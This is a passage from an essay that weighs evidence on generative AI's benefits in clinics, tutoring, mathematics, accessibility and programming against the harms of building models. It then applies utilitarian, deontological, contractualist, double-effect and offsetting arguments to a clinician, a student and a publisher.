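Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, many patients therefore see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its computerised records. As an officer types her notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks them and warns her of possible mistakes. She can ignore the warnings. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier version gave advice only when officers asked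 for it, and Penda redesigned it to run in the background.

Devex reports that in a study of nearly 40,000 visits, OpenAI and Penda found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. But OpenAI sells the model, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others, then followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest.

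The raw figures are slightly misleading, because the two groups of officers saw patients in different places. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and the others saw 24. After adjusting for such differences, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial didn't show that patients recovered better with the tool.

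The officers' work did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. The tool made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or treated high blood pressure. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only a fifth of these warnings, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Patients might gain more if officers heeded the good warnings, but a clinic can't count on officers to do so.

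One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her story is consistent with the trial, which was too small to measure rare events. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Independent reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but a trial of this size could have missed rare harms.

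The people who stand to benefit have few alternatives, and the tool is cheap. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, each failure prevented costs about $8. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system. Older software with fixed rules could give some of the same reminders without a language model, but it often requires a lot of data entry and handles unusual cases poorly. More doctors would probably help more, but they would also cost far more.

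Penda already audits its officers' work, so clinics with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool, though nobody can tell from this trial. The trial also provides little evidence about the nurse who has a chatbot translate discharge instructions, because the nurse can't read the translation and so can't judge it the way Njeri can judge the advice she gets.

### Tutors and shortcuts

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of a chatbot as an English tutor in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 volunteered for after-school sessions, and a lottery decided who could attend. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt designed to make Copilot act as a tutor rather than hand out answers, and walked around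 to keep them on task.

After six weeks, the students who had won places scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who hadn't. A gain of that size would move an average student ahead of about 60% of her classmates. The students who had won places also did better on the school's end-of-term exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. De Simone and colleagues say the gain would normally take 1.5 to 2 years of schooling, which shows how slowly these students usually progress.

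However, the losers of the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial compared up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with none. It can't show how much the students would have learned from a teacher and a textbook in the same time. Also, only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, and if weaker students were more likely to miss it in one group than in the other, the estimate is wrong. Some losers got into the sessions anyway, which would make the measured gain too small.

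Simpler software has achieved similar results. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used software to adjust exercises to each student's level, without a chatbot. It raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations in Hindi and 0.37 in mathematics over four and a half months. Such software can be expensive to license, though, while Copilot was free to the schools and needed no bank of exercises. Students at every level gained from the Nigerian sessions, but those with better marks and those from better-off homes gained most. For many of the poorest, the sessions were among their first times using a computer.

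Without guidance, a chatbot can leave students worse off. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat window solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints prepared by teachers did about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI.

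American undergraduates fared better with an ordinary chatbot in a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, small enough that chance might explain it. Cheating may account for some of the first gap, since more students in the AI sessions broke the test rules, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a fifth.

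Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. Those who mostly asked it to explain things still seemed slightly ahead on the test. Fewer than ten students had it do nearly all the work, and students chose how to use it, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered some students towards learning with the same AI tool instead of getting answers from it. In four of them, those students later scored higher.

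Walker, Fesler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a Stanford review from November 2026. They describe a study of a mathematics platform that offered some problems as text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others as graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests, relative to the graph problems. The students probably used ChatGPT to skip the practice and so learned less.

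The Stanford team keeps a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies, but only 32 met the standard. A language model did the first screening and may have rejected some good papers. Walker and colleagues conclude that using AI to understand material is more likely to help than having it produce the work, but that neither helps consistently. They found little evidence on whether gains last longer than a week.

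The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he counts 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers might be hiding bad results, he looked at 14 studies whose plans were public before the data came in, and 9 of those were positive. That is reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a moderate bias. There is also reason to worry about the wider literature. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of other studies. All 39 favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws among them.

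Deming and the Stanford team disagree less about what works. Deming thinks AI can be an excellent tutor for students who do their own thinking first. He also praises a trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone that found large gains in mathematics, though again compared with students who had only their usual lessons. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports another success. But AI tutors meant to help students don't always do so. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one that may have helped struggling middle-school students with mathematics and another that made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

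So a student who says ChatGPT helps her learn may be right or wrong, and she can't easily tell which. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the students who weren't allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times its actual effect.

### Two results in mathematics

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a known estimate. Each did a substantial part of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Software checked the individual steps, but *AI may have helped solve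 the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that people still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value a proof partly for its ideas, so much of the benefit will come only if somebody can explain this proof.

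The second result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about them. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement.

Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it is hard to argue that a cheaper method was available. Mathematicians benefit first, and everyone else benefits only in that people now know something they didn't.

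AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People sometimes cite it as another scientific success of generative AI, and its latest version does build up a structure by a method similar to an image generator's. But AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures and sequences that scientists had put in public databases for others to use, not from novels or illustrators' portfolios. Its benefits didn't depend on the wrongs that novelists complain of, so they can't justify those wrongs.

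### Blind users and second languages

People with disabilities have some of the strongest reasons to use these tools, but studies of how well the tools serve them tend to be small. In a 2024 study by Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 16 blind or low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that described their photos. They used it to check the features of familiar objects and to avoid dangerous ones, but rated their satisfaction below 3 out of 5 on average. In a 2025 follow-up, some of the same researchers tested an app built on a newer model that handles both pictures and text. The six participants whose entries they analysed rated their satisfaction at about 4 out of 5.

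These participants also trusted the app with things like medicine doses. This could greatly help someone who lives alone, but a blind user can't easily tell when the app has misread a label. The studies recorded what people thought of the descriptions, not whether the app made them safer or more independent. Sometimes there are simpler alternatives. Ordinary text recognition can read a letter aloud, and sighted volunteers already describe things over video calls. But a volunteer isn't always available, and some people would rather not show a stranger their bank statement or bathroom.

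The best evidence that the tools help people who work in a second language comes from *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support agents. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and wrote to American customers. The agents' English became more fluent with the AI assistant, which also benefited their employer and its customers.

Hong's use of a model to read a German essay had a different kind of benefit, one that went entirely to the reader. Hong found ordinary machine translation too crude for that essay, though it would work well for a simple text such as a bus timetable.

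### Faster work and unchanged profits

Researchers have tested the tools most on programming. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews the first three results in the table, and the last comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond.

| People and task | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Developers writing one small program | 56% faster | The less experienced |
| 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company | 26% more work completed | Junior developers |
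| Experienced developers working on their own open-source projects | 19% slower | Nobody clearly |
| About 5,000 customer support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | The less skilled |

The research group METR ran the trial that found a slowdown. It had only 16 developers, but they worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that these developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Economists had predicted that it would save 39%. In the trial with one small program, by contrast, participants underestimated how much time AI had saved them.

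These trials tested older tools than today's coding agents, so the results may understate what current models can do. METR ran another study, but *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that METR called its February 2026 result for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". Developers who rely heavily on AI may not join a study that sometimes forbids it, so the study may miss the people who benefit most.

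O'Brien and colleagues found that, among scientists who program, the best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI-written code they accepted at a time. People who accept a lot of code may be getting more done, or they may be checking less. *Vibe Coding* also cites data on 22,000 developers showing that their individual output rose, but that bugs and time spent reviewing code rose several times faster, which can cancel out the time a company gains when individual programmers work faster.

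McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and that share had not risen. The survey covers all kinds of AI and relies on companies' own reports. A firm can also benefit without higher profits, such as when competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers or its staff go home earlier. But these benefits are probably modest for most people so far. In the Danish study of exposed occupations, chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average.

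This is weak support for the companies' promises of a transformed economy, but an average can hide large differences between workers. An inexperienced support agent gains much more than 3%, and a tired doctor may value half an hour saved on paperwork more than an economic estimate would suggest. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether a particular person's use of AI at work does enough good to justify it.

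### Losing skills

Some evidence supports Bender and Muldowney's worry that people who use AI lose skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics adopted it. The study was not randomised, so some other change may have caused the drop. The system also analyses images rather than generating anything, but doctors could come to depend on a language model in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study because clinical officers might lose skills too.

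A randomised experiment by researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem among programmers learning an unfamiliar set of tools. O'Brien and colleagues quote its conclusion that AI help "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". On average, the help didn't save much time either. Contractor and Reyes note that programmers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who handed the work over to it.

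People can also learn from using AI. Customer support agents who had used the assistant kept working faster when it was temporarily unavailable, which suggests they had learned from its advice. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can presumably see why the tool's draft is better or worse than her own, while a junior lawyer may simply accept it.

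Junior programmers and inexperienced agents gain the most output from AI, but they also have the most left to learn. A firm that wants experienced programmers in ten years has a reason to make its juniors write some code themselves, even if that is slower today. Lost learning matters much less when someone doesn't need the skill. A programmer who will use a set of tools only once can let a model handle that work.

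### Whether these benefits need a mass market

None of these benefits requires a billion people to generate pictures for fun, but they do depend partly on many people paying for the same models. Penda buys a few cents' worth of GPT-4o per patient, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. Both used general models that cost a great deal to build, and companies build them because they expect very many people to pay for them. If everyone except clinics and mathematicians stopped using language models, the remaining customers would have to pay much more, or the companies would train fewer and smaller models.

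Penda could probably keep its tool even then. The best open-weight models now perform better than the version of GPT-4o used in the trial, and a clinic could run one for years after its developer closed. Public money could also pay for new models, though nobody has tested whether one like Apertus would give good enough advice in a clinic. AlphaFold never needed consumers of its own, but Google's advertising business helped pay for it.

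The Nigerian schools depended on the mass market more directly. They used Copilot because it was free, and Microsoft gives it away to attract customers elsewhere. A government could pay for access instead, if it had the money and thought tutoring was the best use of it.

Blind people may depend more than any other users on everyone else's use of generative AI. Few developers would spend billions of dollars on a model that describes photographs if only blind people would buy it. Blind people can get photo-description apps cheaply because companies built the underlying models for a much larger market.

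## Whether benefits to some can outweigh wrongs to others

When a blind man uses an app to read his medicine labels, an illustrator whose pictures helped train the app's model does not benefit. If the same person were both harmed and helped, there would be little to argue about, since she could decide for herself whether the benefit was worth the harm, as a patient does before a painful operation. Moral theories disagree about when one person may gain at another's expense. With chatbots, the people who lose include writers whose work a developer took, data workers, and people who live beside data centres.

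### Adding up benefits and harms

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everybody's equally. The net-benefit formula for a single use works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the usual objection, in which a surgeon could save five people who need transplants by cutting up a healthy patient for the parts. If nothing else were at stake, killing the healthy patient would be right by the utilitarian standard, because it would save five lives and end one.

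The same objection applies to data work. Suppose, with invented figures, that labelling violent text lowers one worker's welfare by 10,000 points, and that the resulting filter makes a chatbot slightly more pleasant for 20 million people, who gain 0.001 points each. Together they gain 20,000 points, so judged by total welfare, it is better to make her do it. A utilitarian can reply that the company would have done better to build the filter while also paying for shorter shifts and counselling. That is a reason to blame the company, but it gives no reason to blame a user, who never had that option.

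Summing benefits and harms is lenient towards users in general, because the wrongs done in making a model are the same whether or not they use it. It also doesn't easily explain the complaint of a novelist who lost no money when a developer copied her book. But it works well for harms spread over many people, since a million small losses add up to a large one. It doesn't require anyone to consult the victims. The person doing the sum has to guess how badly strangers suffer, and she has an interest in guessing low.

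### Rights as limits on adding up

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong however good their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one version of deontology gives each person a right not to have her body, labour or talent used without her consent. This explains why the transplant is wrong, since the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body. It also explains why most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Turning the trolley doesn't use the one worker, because the five would survive even if nobody stood on the other track.

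On this view, the writer has the strongest complaint, because the developer needed her work and didn't ask. The data centre would run just as well if the neighbour moved away, so nobody is using him, and the harm from his bad air can be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way. The data worker agreed to her job, so her complaint depends on whether poverty or missing information weakened her consent.

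Under this version, benefits gained by using people without their consent can't count in favour of using them, so a developer couldn't defend taking a writer's work by pointing to the patients its model has helped.

It is less clear what the right requires of users, who took nothing. Many deontologists distinguish doing a wrong from enabling someone else to do it. They hold that, to stop terrorists from killing his family, a man may drive them to a place where they can kill a policeman, but may not kill the policeman himself. A user at most enables the company's next wrong, so her reasons for using the model can be weighed against that wrong. A critic could answer that she uses the writer's talent whenever she runs the model. In a sense she does, but a right that broad would also forbid reading a history book whose author had plagiarised a chapter.

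Few people think rights hold whatever the consequences. *Threshold deontologists* think rights give way when the alternative is bad enough, so it might be permissible to torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives but not to save two. In some versions, the threshold is lower for lesser wrongs. Sloan thinks cures for many diseases would make it okay to have built language models. This view fits the pattern, since copying a web page is much less serious than torture.

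Nobody has a good explanation of why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. A threshold also has an odd implication. If an act would save slightly too few people to be permissible, putting one more person in danger and then saving her with the rest could make it permissible. Similarly, an AI company whose benefits fell slightly short could reach the threshold by making more people depend on its model. Critics would be right not to count needs that the company had created itself.

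### Whose complaint is strongest

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also rejects adding up benefits across people, but in a different way. In his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as general rules for how people behave. We test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it one at a time, so many small objections can't combine to defeat one large one.

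Suppose a company saves each of its users a cent a month by giving its labellers no counselling. On Scanlon's theory, a labeller with post-traumatic stress disorder has a far stronger objection to this than any user has to paying the extra cent, however many users there are. Scanlon also thinks it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Better pay and care for data workers would cost a large AI company very little compared with its other spending, so his theory counts strongly against refusing to provide them.

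A user is in a different position, because refusing to use a chatbot wouldn't treat the labeller's disorder and might help to end the labeller's job. The labeller therefore has little reason to reject a principle that lets people use chatbots, but more reason to reject one that lets them ignore a petition or union appeal they could support in five minutes.

People can object to a rule for reasons other than their welfare. If a lawn stays healthy as long as 90% of people keep off it, people could still reasonably reject a rule that lets only a privileged minority walk there. Writers could object in the same way to a rule that lets AI companies copy without asking while everyone else has to get permission, even if the copying left no writer worse off.

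Scanlon's test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, whether or not they have actually objected. A user can therefore apply it without finding the writers and data workers, but she has to imagine their objections and may do it badly. For example, an outsider might have guessed that data workers want a boycott, but those who organise mostly ask for better terms.

This theory has the most trouble with small harms to many people. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a choice between giving one person 40 more years of life and giving five more years to her and to each of a million others. Comparing people one by one favours the 40 years, because nobody else stands to lose more than five. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong. By the same reasoning, pollution that shortened the lives of 100,000 neighbours by a week each would be acceptable if it gave one patient an extra year, though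 the neighbours would lose over 1,900 years between them. Some of Scanlon's followers accept such results, and others look for a way to take into account how many people are affected.

The neighbours may do better to object that the company took too few precautions. Scanlon discusses a city that has to move hazardous waste and can't avoid releasing some of it. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows this if leaving the waste in place is more dangerous and the officials take every reasonable precaution. A company can't defend itself this way if it runs gas turbines beside a neighbourhood without using the pollution controls that are available.

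### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, depends on how a harm comes about. One bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Another destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. According to the doctrine, the first acts wrongly and the second may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions for causing a serious harm:

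1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The harm is not a means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Many defenders add that the person must look for less harmful ways to achieve the good and make some sacrifice herself to reduce the harm.

A data centre's pollution is a side effect that the company would gladly do without, while copying a writer's work is a means, because the developer can't train a model without text. Harm to the data worker falls in between, because the company needs her to read violent text but has no use for the nightmares it gives her. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought a harm takes more good to justify when it comes from deliberately involving the victim in a plan. By his account, the company would need a better justification for the nightmares than for equally harmful pollution.

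The doctrine has two well-known weaknesses. First, some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether anyone intends them. A publisher that stops paying an illustrator might say that it intends only to save her fee and merely foresees that she will lose it, but the saving and the loss are the same money. Second, people are more inclined to call a harm intentional when they already disapprove of the act, so calling it intentional may depend on the moral judgment it is supposed to support. Scanlon rejects the doctrine. If a dying patient wants the only drug that will relieve her pain, and it will also kill her, he thinks the doctor's aim doesn't affect whether giving it is permissible.

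The wrongs done in making a model aren't effects of a user's act, because they came first. The harms she adds are side effects, but they are justified only if the good is in proportion to them. *Principle of Double Effect*, a short bioethics guide, compares two medicines that each kill a very small number of people through allergic reactions. It may be right to sell one that saves many lives, but selling one that treats acne is much harder to justify. Likewise, using electricity to help with a diagnosis is easier to justify than using the same amount to make a hundred joke pictures.

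### Bowman's rule

Bowman thinks the purpose of theories that weigh harms against benefits is to justify harm. He holds that "harm always outweighs pleasure", because neither comes in amounts that anyone could compare. In his view, people have a duty not to cause harm but no duty to cause pleasure.

Under this rule, anyone who can choose between a harmful act and a harmless one should choose the harmless one. If generating a joke picture does any foreseeable harm, nobody should generate it, however many people would enjoy it. Bowman avoids forbidding nearly everything because he thinks most individual uses cause no harm and asks people to consider only consequences they can reasonably foresee.

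Bowman's framework works badly when refusing to use AI also harms someone. Suppose a doctor can use a model that adds slightly to local air pollution, or leave it off and probably miss a child's heart defect. Bowman says that if every choice causes harm, his framework makes none of them unethical and otherwise doesn't help. He would rather "admit ignorance than admit paradoxes". But then the doctor does nothing wrong by leaving the model off and letting the child die, which is harder to believe than the claim that some harms are bigger than others. Without comparing quantities of harm, Bowman can't explain why the child's life matters more than a slight increase in pollution.

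### Whether paying can cancel the harm

A user who worries about these harms might try *offsetting*, or doing a separate good to cancel them. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, use an example to distinguish several ways of doing this. Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, though he has still wronged her. If he instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he helps other people but does nothing for Gemma.

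Cutting emissions elsewhere looks like catching the brick, and it is cheap. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) puts the cost of offsetting an average American's 14 tonnes at $210 a year, or about $15 a tonne. At that price, Hausfather could offset his year of heavy AI use for about $5.50, and someone who sends 20 short messages a day could offset a year of use for a cent. But the paper denies that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting.

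Carbon offsets work in different ways. The Conversation's *Big business greenwash or a climate saviour* accepts that someone who takes as much carbon out of the air as she put in adds nothing to global warming. Paying somebody else to emit less is different, just as a man who drives dangerously through a crowded street can't excuse himself by saying that he paid his neighbour not to.

John and colleagues object even to offsetting emissions by removing carbon. The weather is so sensitive that emitting a tonne in one place and absorbing a tonne in another will change when and where storms form decades later. As a result, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, while others will be saved. They therefore think an offset is more like Hiroki's gift to the charity. They compare it to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family inside and then pays for fire safety abroad.

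Someone who offsets can reply that, as far as anybody can tell, she hasn't increased anyone's risk. John and colleagues answer with the example of a mercenary who fires into a crowd and then throws in a bulletproof vest, so that each person's risk, as far as she knows, is the same as before. The mercenary clearly acts wrongly. But she fires to kill, while someone who runs a chatbot doesn't want a storm to hit anybody. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, argues that moving climate harms around needn't be unjust and is unavoidable anyway. *Offsetting Harm* concludes that the ordinary rule against doing harm should change to allow some offsetting. The case for offsetting small emissions therefore seems good, provided the offset really removes the carbon.

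John and colleagues also argue, more generally, that if a payment can make one small wrong permissible, a slightly larger payment should do the same for a slightly worse wrong, and so on until a large enough payment makes arson permissible. The blog post *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) suggests that people can offset diffuse harms that violate nobody's rights, such as breathing out carbon dioxide, but not wrongs to particular people, such as murder. One commenter objected that a factory that dumps mercury in a river wrongs the people downstream, even if nobody knows which of them will fall ill. So the boundary is not sharp, and a data centre's pollution of one neighbourhood may be a wrong that cannot be offset.

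An offset clearly can't replace consent. Tonnes of carbon are interchangeable, but a poet can't consent on a novelist's behalf. A user who pays some other artist is doing what Hiroki does when he gives to the charity. Paying the artist whose work the developer took would at least compensate her. *Can we offset immorality?* (2016) gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to watch a friend's game and buys her dinner instead, which may be fine if the friend prefers dinner. Some artists would similarly be happy with a fair fee. Kibblesmith, who refused $2,500 for his children's book, would not, and nobody else can accept for him.

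Levenstrong thinks the remedy for taking writers' work is "payment, not prohibition". He thinks a minister who uses a chatbot should buy books, support authors' claims and say openly that the question of payment is unresolved. He admits that licensing deals leave out the small-press poet, the blogger, and the preacher who posted twenty years of sermons. Buying books would help those of them who have books to sell. But buying books would be just as good without using the chatbot, so it can't be what makes using the chatbot permissible.

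### Three cases

Suppose a clinician in a remote clinic is unsure what is wrong with a sick child and has no specialist to call, but has an AI tool that can suggest what she may have missed. A student has finished an essay and wants a chatbot to polish the sentences, which her course allows. A publisher that usually pays the same illustrator $1,500 for a cover plans instead to use an image generator whose developer trained it on her pictures without asking her.

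The table is based on the assumptions that each use does a little harm, through the electricity it consumes and the demand it adds, and that the clinician's tool does more good than her judgement alone.

| Way of deciding | Clinician | Student | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Should use it | May use it if it really helps | Depends on who needs the money more |
| Rights, with a threshold | May use it | Probably may | Probably wrong |
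| Strongest complaint | Should use it | May use it | Wrong |
| Double effect | May use it | May use it if nothing less harmful would do | Unclear |
| Bowman's rule | May use it or refuse | Wrong | Wrong |

**The clinician.** The child could gain a great deal, and one consultation adds very little harm. Nobody who bears part of that harm has as strong an objection as the child has to worse care, so Scanlon's test supports using the tool, as does adding up benefits and harms. The clinician uses nobody as a means, and by assumption she has no less harmful way to get the advice. If rights do count against using the tool, the stakes may be high enough to outweigh them. Only Bowman's rule makes refusing equally acceptable. The main uncertainty is whether patients recover better with such a tool, which the Kenyan trial didn't show.

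**The student** gains little, but a few messages do very little harm. Under double effect, she should consider whether an ordinary grammar checker would be enough. On the rights view, whether she may use the model depends on whether running it violates writers' rights. If it does, she can't appeal to the threshold, because a smoother paragraph doesn't avert a disaster. Under Bowman's rule, she acts wrongly if polishing the essay herself would do no harm at all, although he would probably deny that her few messages do any harm.

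Some philosophers focus more on how the chatbot affects the student. Tim Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argued in 2024 that having ChatGPT write a humanities essay violates a duty, derived from Immanuel Kant, to develop one's own humanity. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Martin Sticker objects that their argument would require every student to specialise in the humanities. He suggests relying instead on Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means, which he applies to workers. Aylsworth and Castro reply to his criticisms in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026). The duty they describe has less force against a student who has already done the thinking and only wants better sentences. In an addition to his essay, Bowman also finds it compelling that a model can harm its user by stunting her learning.

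**The publisher.** Suppose the generated cover costs $50 in staff time, so the publisher saves $1,450. The illustrator loses $1,500 but can earn $500 elsewhere in the time the cover would have taken, so she is $1,000 worse off. Adding up the gains and losses favours the publisher unless each dollar matters at least 1.45 times as much to her as to whoever gets the saving. That is quite possible if the saving goes to rich shareholders, and less likely if it pays for a first novel that the publisher would otherwise have rejected.

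Her objection is stronger than the publisher's on Scanlon's test, because she loses income to a machine built from her pictures without her agreement, while the publisher would only have to keep paying its usual price. The rights view also favors her, since the publisher profits from the use of her talent at her expense, though it didn't do the copying itself. Double effect gives no clear answer, because it is hard to separate the publisher's saving from her loss.

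The publisher might argue that a generated cover is better for the climate. De Fine Licht cites an estimate that producing text and images with AI can emit 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than equivalent human work. But an illustrator who loses a commission still heats her house, so much of that saving may never happen. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* recommends that publishers avoid any use of AI that may affect creative workers' rights or careers. This recommendation seems too broad, because almost any new technology affects somebody's career.

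### What would change the verdicts

If the clinician could phone a specialist who gave better advice, she should do that, and if the tool misled her more often than it helped, she shouldn't use it. How the developer trained the model matters much less to her decision. The child would need the diagnosis just as much whether the developer had paid every writer generously or paid nobody, so her reason to use the tool would hardly change.

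The verdict on the student changes if the assignment is meant to give her practice in writing clear sentences, because she would miss what she was supposed to learn. If the chatbot used ten times as much electricity, the verdict would stay the same, because the amount would still be small. A model like Comma, trained on openly licensed text, would remove most of the doubt about writers' rights, but it wouldn't give her that practice.

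If the publisher switched to a generator trained only on pictures whose artists had agreed, the illustrator would lose the same income. Adding up benefits and harms would therefore give the same answer as before, and her loss would still be a harm under Bowman's rule. But she could no longer complain that anyone had used her work without permission, and her objection would be like that of a baker who loses customers to a competitor. Using the generator would then probably be acceptable under the rights view and Scanlon's test. Carbon offsets would change nothing for her, and doubling the publisher's saving would affect only the sum of benefits and harms. If the publisher would never have hired anybody, as with a charity printing a free leaflet, no illustrator loses a commission and the case becomes much more like the student's.
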